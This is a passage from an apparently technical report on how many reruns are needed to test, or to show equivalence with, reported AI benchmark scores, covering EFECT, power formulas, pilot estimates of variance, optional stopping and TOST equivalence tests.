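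The frequency range matters for benchmark scores. A bell curve's characteristic function falls to about 0.01 at a frequency of 3/σ, and 84 of EFECT's 100 frequencies are higher than that. At those frequencies, two bell-shaped distributions are nearly indistinguishable even if their averages differ, so their ECFs differ almost entirely by chance. Because the EFECT error is an unweighted maximum, this noise can hide a real difference at a low frequency. Energy distance avoids the problem by giving high frequencies little weight.

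High frequencies can help when a distribution has fine structure, such as several narrow humps, but they also make the test sensitive to rounding. In the worked case with two simulation programs, the curator failed to reproduce the modeller's results until the modeller rounded them to six significant figures, the default precision of the curator's software.

Rounding could have a much larger effect on benchmark scores. Suppose two teams each run the DeepSWE-preview agent thousands of times on 500 tasks. One team records exact scores, which move in steps of 0.2 points, and the other rounds its scores to whole percentages. At a frequency of one full turn per percentage point, the rounded scores all land on the same point of the circle, so their ECF equals 1. The exact scores land about equally often on five evenly spaced points, so their ECF is close to 0. The EFECT error is therefore about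 1, as large as for two very different systems, even though both teams ran the same agent. The teams would have to round their scores the same way before comparing ECFs.

A threshold of 0.075 is also harder to meet in some studies than in others, even though the error always lies between 0 and 2. Reporting more outputs or more points in time makes a large distance at one of them more likely. For this reason, the infection model needed 10,120 runs, while a single benchmark score with a bell-shaped distribution would need about 6,000.

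### What benchmark reports could borrow

An EFECT report preserves more of the distribution than an average and standard deviation do, and its size doesn't grow with the number of runs. This is useful for a simulation with 10,000 runs that records several outputs at hundreds of time points. But most benchmark reports cover so few runs that the raw scores take less space. An ECF at 100 frequencies consists of 200 numbers, a cosine part and a sine part for each frequency, while ten runs produce only ten scores. The raw scores can also be used in a permutation test.

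The EFECT report also gives a separate ECF for each output, so it can't show a change in how cost relates to score. A table listing each run's cost and score could show one.

The stopping rule is more useful to benchmark developers. A developer who keeps adding runs until the average looks good will publish an inflated score. Under EFECT's rule, the developer stops when the distribution is precise enough, whatever the average is, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the error between halves unchanged.

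Other modellers have used less demanding rules. *Exploring the emergence and evolution of population patterns of leisure-time physical activity* describes running an agent-based model of exercise habits to generate 20 sets of runs at each of 12 set sizes, from 1 run to 100. To find the smallest size at which the sets agreed closely, the modellers compared them using the Vargha–Delaney A measure, the probability that a value from one set exceeds a value from another, counting ties as half. An A of 0.5 means neither set tends to have higher values, and 0.44 or 0.56 counts as a small difference. Like the Mann–Whitney test, this check can miss a difference in spread.

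A benchmark developer could commit in advance to a target standard error for the average score. If σ is 1.5 points, reaching a standard error of 0.5 points takes nine runs. The developer should estimate σ from the item results rather than from a few run totals, because totals that happen to be close together would make σ look too small and end the series too early.

An EFECT report for an AI system would also need to describe the system in more detail than a report for a simulation does. A simulation's published equations stay the same, and the curator can implement them independently. An auditor of a commercial language model usually has only a model name and an API, and the provider can change the model behind that name. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) describes an archive that records the model version, the time of each observation,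 the sampling settings and the random seeds. The paper uses "exact reproduction" only for reanalysing the archived observations, and treats new observations as statistical replications because the model may have changed since publication.

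## How many reruns are needed

EFECT's stopping rule would take thousands of benchmark runs because it requires a precise description of the whole distribution. An auditor who only wants to detect a drop of a stated size needs far fewer. That number depends on the size of the drop, the run-to-run standard deviation σ, the false alarm rate and the power.

### The formula for a difference in averages

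Suppose the developer and the auditor each make n runs, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the same known standard deviation σ. Each average has a variance of σ²/n, so the gap between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). At the 5% level, the test rejects the null hypothesis when the gap is more than 1.96 standard errors in either direction.

If the true averages differ by Δ, the observed gap scatters around Δ. In 80% of cases it is larger than Δ minus 0.84 standard errors. The test therefore has 80% power when Δ equals 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

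Δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/n), which gives n = 2 × 2.80² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7(σ/Δ)².

With a σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs a side, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

In practice the tester has to estimate σ from the same runs, and a t-test allows for this by setting a higher threshold. This raises the counts to 10 and 37. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, a 2026 study of models that revise the software around them, reports a similarly small correction in its power calculation, from 124 observations to 126.

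Higher power and fewer false alarms both require more runs. For 90% power, the multiplier is 21.0 instead of 15.7, which raises the number of runs needed on each side to detect a 2-point difference from 9 to 12. An auditor who tests ten benchmarks at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm even if none of them has changed. Testing each at 0.5% keeps the overall rate below 5%, but requires 15 runs a side on every benchmark.

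The size of the benchmark matters as much as the number of runs. If outcomes on different items are independent, doubling the number of similar items halves σ², so the total number of task attempts needed stays the same however they are divided into runs. For the DeepSWE-preview agent, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 4,400 attempts on each side, or 9 runs of 500 tasks. On a 30-problem mathematics competition with a similar mix of easy and hard problems, it would take 148 runs on each side.

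### Run counts on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues derived the same formula and applied it to the largest set of repeated coding-agent runs described so far. They tested Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2, each with two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and pass it the results. DeepSWE-preview had been trained with one of them, R2E-Gym. The researchers wrote the other, a minimal scaffold called nano-agent, themselves so that no model could have trained on it.

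Each pairing was run ten times at each of two temperatures, totaling 120 runs and 60,000 task attempts. Within each set of ten identical runs, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. These gaps are consistent with a normal distribution, since ten draws typically span about three standard deviations, and the standard deviation (σ) ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. The gap tends to widen as runs are added, so σ is a better basis for deciding how many reruns to make.

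With nano-agent and the recommended temperature, two DeepSWE-preview runs typically first differed at the fifth token. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify such differences and make scores vary more. That may happen on individual tasks, but σ for 500 independent pass/fail tasks can't exceed 2.2 points. Even at that limit, 20 runs on each side would be enough to detect a 2-point difference.

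| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

Bjarnason and colleagues give these counts for each agent, at 80% power and the 5% significance level. The smallest counts require knowing σ in advance. A tester with only two single scores can't run a t-test, because those scores contain no information about σ.

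Reruns take considerable but not prohibitive computing time. The researchers used about 3,500 GPU-hours (hours on the specialised chips that run AI models) for 80 runs of the two models they hosted themselves, or about 44 GPU-hours a run. At that rate, nine reruns would take about 400 GPU-hours, and 36 about 1,600.

### The price of a general test

The formula applies to a test that compares only averages. The Epps–Singleton test also responds to differences in spread and shape, but it needs more runs to detect the same shift in the average.

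The choice of frequencies is not the reason. If the scores follow a bell curve, the sine at the lower Epps–Singleton frequency keeps about 98% of the information they carry about a small shift, and adding the sine at the higher frequency raises this to about 99.8%.

The Epps–Singleton test needs more runs than a test of averages because it measures four numbers instead of one. When the distributions differ, a test statistic tends to exceed its usual chance values by an amount called the noncentrality, which grows in proportion to the number of runs. For a test of averages, the noncentrality is the square of Δ measured in standard errors, so 80% power requires 2.80², or 7.85. The Epps–Singleton statistic adds up chance variation in four directions, although a shift in the average moves the scores' characteristic function in essentially one. Its rejection threshold is therefore 9.49 instead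 of 3.84, and 80% power requires a noncentrality of 11.94.

Dividing 11.94 by 7.85 gives 1.52, so the test needs about 52% more runs. With a σ of 1.5 points, it needs 14 runs per side for a 2-point difference and 54 for a 1-point difference.

The number of runs actually needed per side for 2 points is somewhat higher than 14. At that size, the small-sample correction multiplies the statistic by 0.69, so the uncorrected value must exceed 13.8. Part of the correction only offsets the statistic's tendency to be too large in small samples. But the variances and covariances of the test's four numbers also have to be estimated from 14 runs per side, and errors in those estimates reduce its power somewhat.

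In return, the auditor gets a chance of detecting a change in spread, but it is small at these sample sizes. Suppose σ rises by half, from 1.5 to 2.25 points, while the average stays the same. The best test compares the two sample variances. The logarithm of their ratio has a standard error of about 2/√(n − 1), and its true value is 2 ln 1.5, or 0.81. Setting 0.81 equal to 2.80 standard errors gives n = 49.

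With 14 runs a side, this specialised test would detect the wider spread only about 31% of the time. An auditor who can do only 10 or 15 reruns should therefore test the average and treat a comparison of spreads as exploratory. Tests for equal variances are also unreliable when scores don't follow a bell curve, so a few unusual runs could cause a rejection even when both samples come from the same distribution.

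### Reruns cannot repair a thin report

The auditor controls only one side of the comparison. If the report covers n runs and the auditor makes m reruns, the standard error of the gap is

σ√(1/n + 1/m).

For 80% power at the 5% level, 1/n + 1/m must be no larger than (Δ/σ)²/7.85, where n is the number of runs the developer did and m is the number of reruns. With a σ of 1.5 points and a difference of 2 points, this limit is 0.2265. More reruns reduce 1/m but do not change 1/n.

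If the report has ten runs, it uses 0.1 of the 0.2265 allowed, and eight reruns are enough for 80% power. A report of five runs uses 0.2, which leaves only 0.0265 for the reruns, so the auditor needs 38 of them. A report of four runs uses 0.25, which exceeds the limit, so no number of reruns can give 80% power.

An even split between the developer and the auditor takes 18 runs, nine each, compared with 43 when the developer makes five and the auditor 38. Campelo and Takahashi (2018), in *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison*, derive the general rule that, when comparing algorithms, each side's share of the runs should be proportional to its standard deviation. Under the null hypothesis that both sides have the same distribution, their standard deviations are equal, so the best split is equal.

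The test is weakest when only a single score was reported. Even if endless reruns revealed the system's current average exactly, the reported score would still have a standard error of σ, so the true averages would have to differ by 2.80σ, or 4.2 points, for 80% power. Ten reruns bring the detectable difference down to 4.4 points if σ is known, so further reruns can lower it by only about 0.2 points.

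The count of 38 also assumes that σ is the same for the reported runs and the reruns. If the auditor allows for different spreads, as Welch's test does, they must estimate σ for the reported runs from those five runs alone. That estimate is imprecise, which raises the threshold and reduces the power.

The same kind of floor appears whenever a tester can average out only one source of error. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* compares 27 series of revisions to a harness, the software that connects a model to its task. The amount of improvement varies between series. Under the study's main planning assumption, the smallest detectable average gain would therefore still be about 5.9 points even if every measurement were repeated without limit, and only adding more series would lower it.

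A developer who publishes five extra runs can therefore help later auditors more than any auditor can afterwards. This is a reason to judge a report by the number of runs behind its average as well as the size of its error bars.

### The smallest p-values that exact tests can give

Small samples also limit how low a permutation test's p-value can go, however far apart the scores are.

With three runs on each side, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1. With four on each side, it is 2/70, or 0.029, and the next smallest is 4/70, or 0.057. So with four runs per side, the test rejects at the 5% level only when every run on one side outscores every run on the other. If the averages differ by 2 points and σ is 1.5, that happens about 24% of the time.

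A test can also reach the 5% level when the two sets of runs differ in size. The table gives the fewest reruns with which a two-sided rank test, such as an exact Mann–Whitney test, can reach that level.

| Reported runs | Fewest reruns | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.036 |

An auditor who suspects inflation before seeing any reruns can use a one-sided test, which takes 19 reruns when there is one reported score. A two-sided test on ranks takes 39 because it splits the 5% significance level between the top and bottom ranks. The auditor can also reach a p-value of 0.05 in either direction with 19 reruns by ranking all the scores by their distance from the overall average, but must choose this statistic in advance.

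A test that can reach the minimum p-value can still have low power. A developer's single score would have to be inflated by about 4 points to have an 80% chance of beating all 19 reruns. Tests that assume a normal distribution have no minimum p-value, but a handful of runs can't verify that the tails have the assumed shape.

### Run counts in other evaluations

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) made 30 runs of every combination they tested. They compared ten reasoning strategies, such as step-by-step prompting and tree search, on one model, and compared 12 models under a common prompt. Both comparisons used six sets of tasks.

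In their power analysis, they first calculated the largest σ at which a t-test could detect a 5-point difference with 90% power, which was 2.1 points. The appendix doesn't give the number of runs per side used to calculate this limit, but five reproduces it. They then calculated that it would take nine runs to show that σ exceeds 2.1 points if it is really 4, and chose 30 to leave room for more demanding analyses.

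Nine is the number of runs needed to show that small comparisons are unreliable, not the number needed to detect a 5-point difference. At a σ of 4 points, detecting a 5-point difference with 90% power takes about 15 runs a side. With 30 runs a side, a test would detect a difference of about 2.9 points with 80% power.

The measured 95% confidence intervals narrowed quickly at first. Across models, the typical width was about 5 points with three runs, 3.2 with ten and 1.85 with 30. Going from ten to 30 runs divided the width by 1.73, as expected. For strategies, the width fell more slowly, from 2.3 to 1.7 points.

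Potatmitis and colleagues also report how often one system outscores another when each runs once. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the best strategy beat its nearest rival 77% of the time. For two bell curves with the same spread, a 77% win rate means their averages are about 1.04 standard deviations apart. Detecting that difference takes about 15 runs a side.

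Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, recommend far fewer runs. They gave eight models 105 mathematics problems in English and Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and ran each condition three times. In 10 of 12 single-run rankings, at least one pair of models was in a different order than in the three-run ranking. Using two runs removed about 83% of these reversals, so the researchers adopted two as their default.

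However, the three-run result includes the runs being tested, so it is not an independent standard. Two of its three runs will tend to agree with it even when all three are misleading. A stable ranking is also a much weaker requirement than a reproduced score.

The study also reports that averaging three runs reduced the standard error by only 5%, from 0.0288 to 0.0273, but states that the error roughly followed the usual square-root rule, which would have reduced it by 42%. The two statements can't describe the same quantity. For an auditor who reruns the same problems, the relevant figure is 42% if the runs are independent.

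Its data on changed answers are more useful for planning. Models in the GPT-4 family gave inconsistent results over three runs on about 35% of problems, and Grok-4 on about 10%. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of mixed results in three runs is 1 − p³ − (1 − p)³, which equals 3p(1 − p). The average of p(1 − p) is therefore a third of the inconsistency rate. On 105 problems, this gives a σ of about 3.3 points for the GPT-4 models and 1.8 for Grok-4. Detecting a 2-point difference would take 44 runs a side for the GPT-4 models and 13 for Grok-4, so the number of runs needed depends on the model, even on the same benchmark.

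The required number can also be much larger. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated that telling two coding agents apart on their flight-delay task would take 39 to 113 runs of each, because the largest gaps between agents using the same model were only about 0.4 to 0.6 of a standard deviation.

### Estimating σ from a pilot

All these calculations need a value for σ, which testers often estimate from a few pilot runs made before the main comparison. The formula squares σ, which magnifies any error in the estimate.

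A pilot usually underestimates the standard deviation, σ. With five runs from a bell curve, the estimate averages about 6% below the true value, and individual pilots can be much further off. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, show the consequences for reinforcement learning, where a run means training a new system by trial and error. In their example, detecting a difference of 0.9σ with 80% power in a one-sided test takes 17 runs per group. A five-run pilot that underestimates σ by 40%, which is one standard deviation below the average result, would lead the researcher to make only seven runs per group, and the real power would be just under 50%.

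Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main comparison than the formula gives. That is sensible for reinforcement learning, but for most benchmark audits a 20-run pilot would be larger than the comparison itself.

Medical researchers have developed a cheaper safeguard. *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* describes a proposal by R. H. Browne to plan with an upper confidence limit for the variance instead of the estimate itself. Browne suggested an 80% limit, which gives the main study at least its intended power in about 80% of cases. The limit is

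s² × k/χ²,

where s is the pilot's standard deviation, k is its degrees of freedom (the number of runs minus one), and χ² is the value that a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom falls below 20% of the time. For a ten-run pilot, the factor k/χ² is 9/5.38, or 1.67. A measured σ of 1.5 points would then call for 15 runs a side to detect a 2-point difference, instead of 9. For a five-run pilot, the factor is 2.43 and the count is 22.

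When item results are available, it is better to estimate σ from them than from run totals, because the estimate is much more precise. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs to get this estimate. Based on the totals of the six SWE-agent runs described earlier, one run per side would seem enough to detect a 2-point difference, but based on the item results, eight per side are needed.

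However, this estimate misses variation shared by all items in a run. If the pilot's run totals vary much more than the item results predict, the tester should use the larger figure to plan the reruns and look for the cause.

A tester without pilot runs can plan with the binomial upper limit. For the DeepSWE-preview agent, that limit is 2.1 points, which means 18 runs per side to detect a 2-point difference. This is twice the number needed, but running too many is safer than running too few.

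The pilot should not determine Δ. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (2026) illustrates why with a trial in which 94% of treated patients and 90% of untreated patients survive. The estimated benefit is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the true benefit is 1 percentage point, a study planned to detect 4 will have only a sixteenth of the patients it needs.

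Campelo and Takahashi ask for a "minimally relevant effect size", the smallest difference with practical consequences, to be chosen before the experiment. For a reported score, this could be the gap to the next model in a ranking, or the loss of accuracy at which a customer would choose another provider. An auditor who sees a 4-point drop in the first two reruns and then plans to detect 4 points is making a mistake.

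### Adding runs until the result is significant

Testing a few reruns, then adding more and retesting if the p-value is above 0.05, raises the risk of a false alarm, because each test is another opportunity for one and the researcher stops as soon as one occurs. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* notes that researchers often see this practice as a legitimate way to increase power.

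*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance of at least one false alarm when a researcher repeatedly tests a growing sample at the 5% level. The figures assume equally spaced tests and normally distributed data with a known variance.

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

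If an auditor can add reruns without limit and retests until p falls below 0.05, the chance of wrongly concluding that an unchanged system has changed is 100%. Leaderboards have the same problem. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reports a simulation in which an observer checked the ranking of six equally accurate models 200 times as results arrived. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of the simulated evaluations.

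The simplest remedy is to fix the number of reruns in advance and test once. An auditor who wants to be able to stop early can plan two tests with a stricter threshold. Suppose a report covers ten runs. The auditor compares it with five reruns and, if necessary, again with ten in total, and rejects the report only if a p-value falls below 0.029. If σ is well known, the overall false alarm rate stays below 5%. When the true difference is 2 points, the plan detects it about 80% of the time, and about 60% of the time the first five reruns are enough.

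Other methods allow a test after every observation. In Khosravi and Huo's method, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets a fixed fraction of it on one model outscoring another. If the model is not better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 units at any point is therefore valid evidence, at the 5% level, that the model is better.

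The method works on item scores and compares different models. It would be very slow if applied directly to whole runs, because the bets must allow for a score moving by 100 points. An average advantage of 2 points can therefore increase the wealth by at most about 2% per pair of runs, and reaching 20 units would typically take at least 150 pairs. Two planned tests suit an audit of 10 or 20 runs much better.

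A stopping rule based on precision, like EFECT's, is less dangerous than one based on significance. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes Bayesian rules of this kind, which combine the data with a prior estimate and stop when the result is precise enough. It warns that the decision to stop can be invalid if the model changes during the evaluation. The usual Bayesian argument that conclusions don't depend on the stopping rule also doesn't guarantee anything about the rate of false alarms, which a developer accused of inflating a score will care about.

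### Choosing the number of reruns

The table below assumes 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The points assume a σ of 1.5, and the second column works for any other σ. The t-test column accounts for estimating σ from the runs. The last three columns treat σ as known, so they are slightly optimistic. "Never" means that even unlimited reruns would not give 80% power.

| Difference at σ = 1.5 | Difference divided by σ | Runs a side, σ known | Runs a side, t-test | Reruns if the report has 1 run | Reruns if the report has 5 runs | Reruns if the report has 10 runs |
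|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.67 | 36 | 37 | never | never | never |
| 1.5 points | 1.00 | 16 | 17 | never | never | 37 |
| 2 points | 1.33 | 9 | 10 | never | 38 | 8 |
| 3 points | 2.00 | 4 | 6 | never | 4 | 3 |
| 4 points | 2.67 | 3 | 4 | never | 2 | 2 |
| 5 points | 3.33 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

For example, an auditor who wants to detect a 3-point drop on a benchmark with a σ of 3 points would use the row for a ratio of 1.00. If the original report used ten runs, the auditor would need 37 reruns. If it used five, no number of reruns would be enough. These counts are for detecting a difference; showing that two systems score nearly the same requires a different test, with its own run counts.

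## Finding no difference and showing that there is none

An auditor whose test finds no significant difference may be tempted to report that the result was reproduced. The argument runs:

1. The test did not reject the null hypothesis that the reported runs and the reruns share one distribution.
2. If the distributions differed, the test would have rejected it.
3. So the distributions are the same, and the result is reproduced.

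The conclusion follows from the premises, but step 2 is true only when the test has high power. For the DeepSWE-preview agent, whose σ is 1.5 points, a t-test with two runs per side would miss a two-point drop 87% of the time and a five-point drop 55% of the time. With three runs per side, a permutation test can never reach significance at the 5% level, so even reruns of a different model would count as a reproduction.

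Large replication projects in other sciences have used this argument, declaring success when neither the original study nor its repeat found a significant effect. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) criticises this standard because small enough samples nearly always meet it. In a cancer biology project, 11 of the 15 effects that were not significant in the original study met it. Pawel and colleagues then applied a different test, which required both studies to rule out an effect larger than 0.74 standard deviations, a generous limit. Only 4 of the 15 passed, and the other 11 were inconclusive.

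*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audits unofficial services that resell access to AI models. It warns that when its test finds no difference between a reseller's outputs and the official ones, this does not prove that the reseller is serving the official model faithfully.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. Two real systems rarely have exactly the same score distribution, so a test with enough runs will reject the hypothesis that they are the same, as Liu and Gandy (2026) note in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*. With about 880 runs on each side, an auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point drop in the DeepSWE-preview agent's average. That drop is one task in 500, and few users would call it a failure to reproduce the score.

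### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the null hypothesis. The auditor first chooses a margin m, the smallest difference that would matter. The null hypothesis is that the true averages differ by at least m, and rejecting it supports the claim that they differ by less than m.

The usual procedure is TOST, short for "two one-sided tests". Let d be the observed gap between the averages and SE its standard error. The first test rejects a true difference of +m or more if (m − d)/SE exceeds the one-sided 5% critical value t. The second rejects a true difference of −m or less if (m + d)/SE exceeds t. The auditor declares equivalence only if both tests reject. The auditor doesn't need to correct for running two tests, because the true difference can't lie beyond both limits at once.

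Both tests reject exactly when the interval d ± t × SE lies entirely between −m and +m. This is a 90% confidence interval because each test has a 5% significance level. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives the standard example from drug testing, where two versions of a drug count as bioequivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their average measurements lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

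Reruns can easily show no significant difference from a reported score without showing equivalence. In the earlier example, four reported runs solved 173 tasks on average and four reruns solved 166, a drop of 7 tasks with a standard error of 3.37. Welch's t-test finds no significant difference (p = 0.09). Suppose the auditor had set an equivalence margin of 10 tasks, or 2 points. The auditor must then rule out both a drop and a rise of 10 tasks or more. The test against the rise rejects, since (10 + 7)/3.37 is about 5.0, but the test against the drop does not, since (10 − 7)/3.37 is only 0.89, which gives a p-value of 0.21. The 90% interval for the drop runs from 0.1 to 2.7 points, so the data have not shown that the agent is within 2 points of its reported score.

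The table adds three invented cases in which the scores on each side have a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| Runs a side | Observed drop | p-value, ordinary t-test | 90% interval for the drop | Conclusion with a 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 points | 0.09 | 0.1 to 2.7 | Unresolved |
| 10 | 3.5 points | below 0.001 | 2.3 to 4.7 | Worse by more than the margin |
| 20 | 0.3 points | 0.53 | −0.5 to 1.1 | Equivalent, no difference detected |
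| 40 | 0.8 points | 0.02 | 0.2 to 1.4 | Equivalent, though a difference was detected |

A difference can be statistically significant and still be small enough to pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found a significant difference between the two languages for four of 12 models. None of these gaps exceeded 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

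Epoch AI's comparison of eight published scores with its own, described earlier, could not have shown that any of the published scores was accurate to within 3 points. The standard errors were at least 2 points, so a 90% interval extends at least 3.3 points either way.

### Knopov and Shvai's study of retrained models

In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) work out how many runs an equivalence test needs when each run trains a new model. They treat a run's score as the training method's long-run average plus a seed effect, which arises because the random seed changes what the model learns, and item noise, which comes from the choice of test items. If the seed effect has variance s², the item noise has variance v, and every run gets fresh test items, a single score has variance s² + v. Adding test items to each run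 reduces only v, while adding runs reduces the effect of both sources on the average score.

Every run of a benchmark uses the same items, so the relevant variance is the variance of run scores on those items. The observed spread of the runs already estimates all of it, and adding v can greatly increase the number of runs required. For 25 language models trained separately with the same recipe, v was 3.6 times the observed variance on SST-2, a test of recognising positive and negative film reviews. Adding v would have raised the requirement from 5 runs to 20.

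For two methods that are truly equal, the number of runs per method is

n ≥ 2(s² + v)(z₁ + z₂)²/m².

At the 5% level, z₁ is 1.645. For 80% power, z₂ is 1.282, instead of the 0.84 used to detect a difference. Two equal systems can fail an equivalence test if the observed gap is too large in either direction, so the 20% failure rate splits into 10% on each side. Knopov and Shvai also give a version based on the t-distribution, which accounts for the variance being estimated from the runs.

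They checked this version by simulating 2,000 experiments for each of 270 combinations of settings: three sizes of seed effect, six run counts from 2 to 20, three accuracy levels and five true differences. When each method had at least five runs and predicted power was at least 20%, the prediction was off by at most 2.5 percentage points. It was unreliable with two or three runs, so they recommend using at least five even when the calculation gives fewer. When the true difference equalled the margin, the test wrongly declared equivalence about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate, and at most 6.3% of the time in any one combination.

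The study grew out of Knopov's earlier published comparison of two ways to train an image model. The score was the AUROC, here the chance that the model rates a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images. Each method had two runs. The two methods' average scores differed by 0.0056, and the equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 gave a p-value of 0.33.

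That experiment had almost no chance of showing that the two methods were equivalent. The runs had a pooled standard deviation of 0.0080, and the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to +0.043. To show equivalence, the interval had to fit between −0.01 and +0.01, but it was almost four times as wide as that range. Even identical averages would not have been enough unless the runs happened to be unusually close together. In a simulation based on the observed variance, two truly equal methods passed about 3% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take 12 runs per method if the methods were truly equal, and about 42 if the true difference were the observed 0.0056.

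The figure of 12 is rough because it depends on a variance estimated from two runs per method. Knopov and Shvai's 95% range for the required number extends from 4 into the thousands. They suggest a pilot of four to six runs per method, and they tested this plan on 1,000 separately trained copies of a small image classifier. When they used the variance from a five-run pilot directly, the main experiment certified equivalence only 60% to 66% of the time instead of the intended 80%. Planning with Browne's upper limit for the variance, described in the previous section, raised this to 78% to 80% but required about 50% more runs.

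### Applying the formula to reruns of one model

An auditor's reruns use a model whose weights stay fixed. The test and the formula still apply, because they need only independent runs whose averages roughly follow a bell curve. The auditor replaces s² + v with σ², the run-to-run variance on the benchmark's own items. Unlike the seed effect, a fixed model's randomness averages out as items are added, if the items vary independently.

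For 80% power when nothing has changed, the formula becomes

runs a side ≈ 17.1(σ/m)².

If σ is known to be 1.5 points, showing equivalence within 2 points takes 10 runs per side, and within 1 point it takes 39. If σ has to be estimated, these rise to 11 and 40. With σ known, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per side and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36, so showing equivalence when the system is unchanged takes only slightly more runs.

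Even a small change in the system sharply raises the number of runs needed. If the reruns truly average 1 point lower, showing that they are within 2 points of the original runs takes 28 runs a side. Tight margins also require more runs when the benchmark is noisy. At the σ of 5.4 points that Vaghasiya and colleagues measured on LiveMCPBench, a 2-point margin would require 125 runs a side.

A report that covers few runs makes it hard to detect a difference, and even harder to show that there is none. With a σ of 1.5 points and a 2-point margin, an auditor needs 10 reruns for 80% power if the report covers ten runs, but 132 if it covers five. If it covers four or fewer, no number of reruns gives that power.

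Rare failures can also lead an auditor to certify equivalence wrongly, as Knopov and Shvai warn. Suppose one rerun in ten scores 20 points lower than usual, which reduces the true average by 2 points. Ten reruns have a 35% chance of containing no failure, in which case they will usually look equivalent to ten good reported runs. The auditor would certify equivalence within 2 points about 27% of the time, although the error rate should be 5%.

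### Choosing the margin

The margin should be the smallest difference that would change a decision. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calls this the "smallest effect size of interest". An auditor can derive it from the claim that the benchmark score supports. DeepSWE-preview averaged 10.5 points more than Qwen3-32B, the model it was built from. If the auditor reruns both models and shows that each average is within 5 points of the reported one, the claim that the extra training helped still holds, because the gap can't have shrunk by more than 10 points. The formula gives only two runs a side, so Knopov and Shvai's minimum of five applies.

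A claim that Devstral-2 beats DeepSWE-preview depends on a gap of 0.5 points. Even if Devstral-2's average were known exactly, the margin for DeepSWE-preview could be no larger than 0.5 points, and a margin that small requires about 155 runs per side. A dozen reruns could therefore support the claim about training without settling this ranking.

An equivalence test shows little when its margin is as large as the effect in dispute. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when language models should use tools instead of reasoning at length, tests whether two conditions are equivalent to within 5 points, using three runs of each. It acknowledges that one of the explanations under test predicts a 5-point effect, so passing the test does not rule that explanation out.

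Some reproduction checks use a fixed tolerance without a confidence interval. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the findings of machine learning papers, accepts a measured number within 5% of the published one unless the paper sets its own standard. For a published score of 34.4%, the tolerance is 1.7 points. Even if the published average were exact, a single rerun of the unchanged agent would fail this check about 25% of the time, and one of an agent that had become 2 points worse would pass about 42% of the time.

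A tolerance based on the reruns' own spread is also flawed, because it widens and becomes easier to pass as the reruns become more erratic. The checkers in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a case study of a benchmark for reproducing research, first look for an exact match. If there is none, they make two more runs and accept the published value if it falls within an interval calculated from the three results. EFECT's acceptance rule is similarly lenient when there are few runs.

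Liu and Gandy suggest setting the margin at the smallest value for which the test has a chosen power. This has the same drawback, because a study with fewer runs gets a wider margin. With a σ of 1.5 points and three runs a side, the margin for comparing averages would be about 3.6 points, regardless of how the score will be used. It is better to keep the original margin and admit that there is too little data to show equivalence within it. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), for example, applies a 2-point margin to 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance exam, but runs no equivalence test on a 77-question exam because the sample is too small.

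Published claims of equivalence rarely state a margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model, which takes less memory to run, performs as well as the original, and none had set a margin in advance. The paper also provides tables of how many test items are needed for 80% power, but the formula behind them uses 0.84 where two equal models require 1.282, so the listed numbers give only about 60% power. In one example, certifying two compressed versions of a model within 2 points would take about 3,780 items, not 2,730.

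An auditor should publish the margin before the reruns and the 90% interval afterwards. Readers who prefer another margin can then compare it with the interval.

### Equivalence of whole distributions

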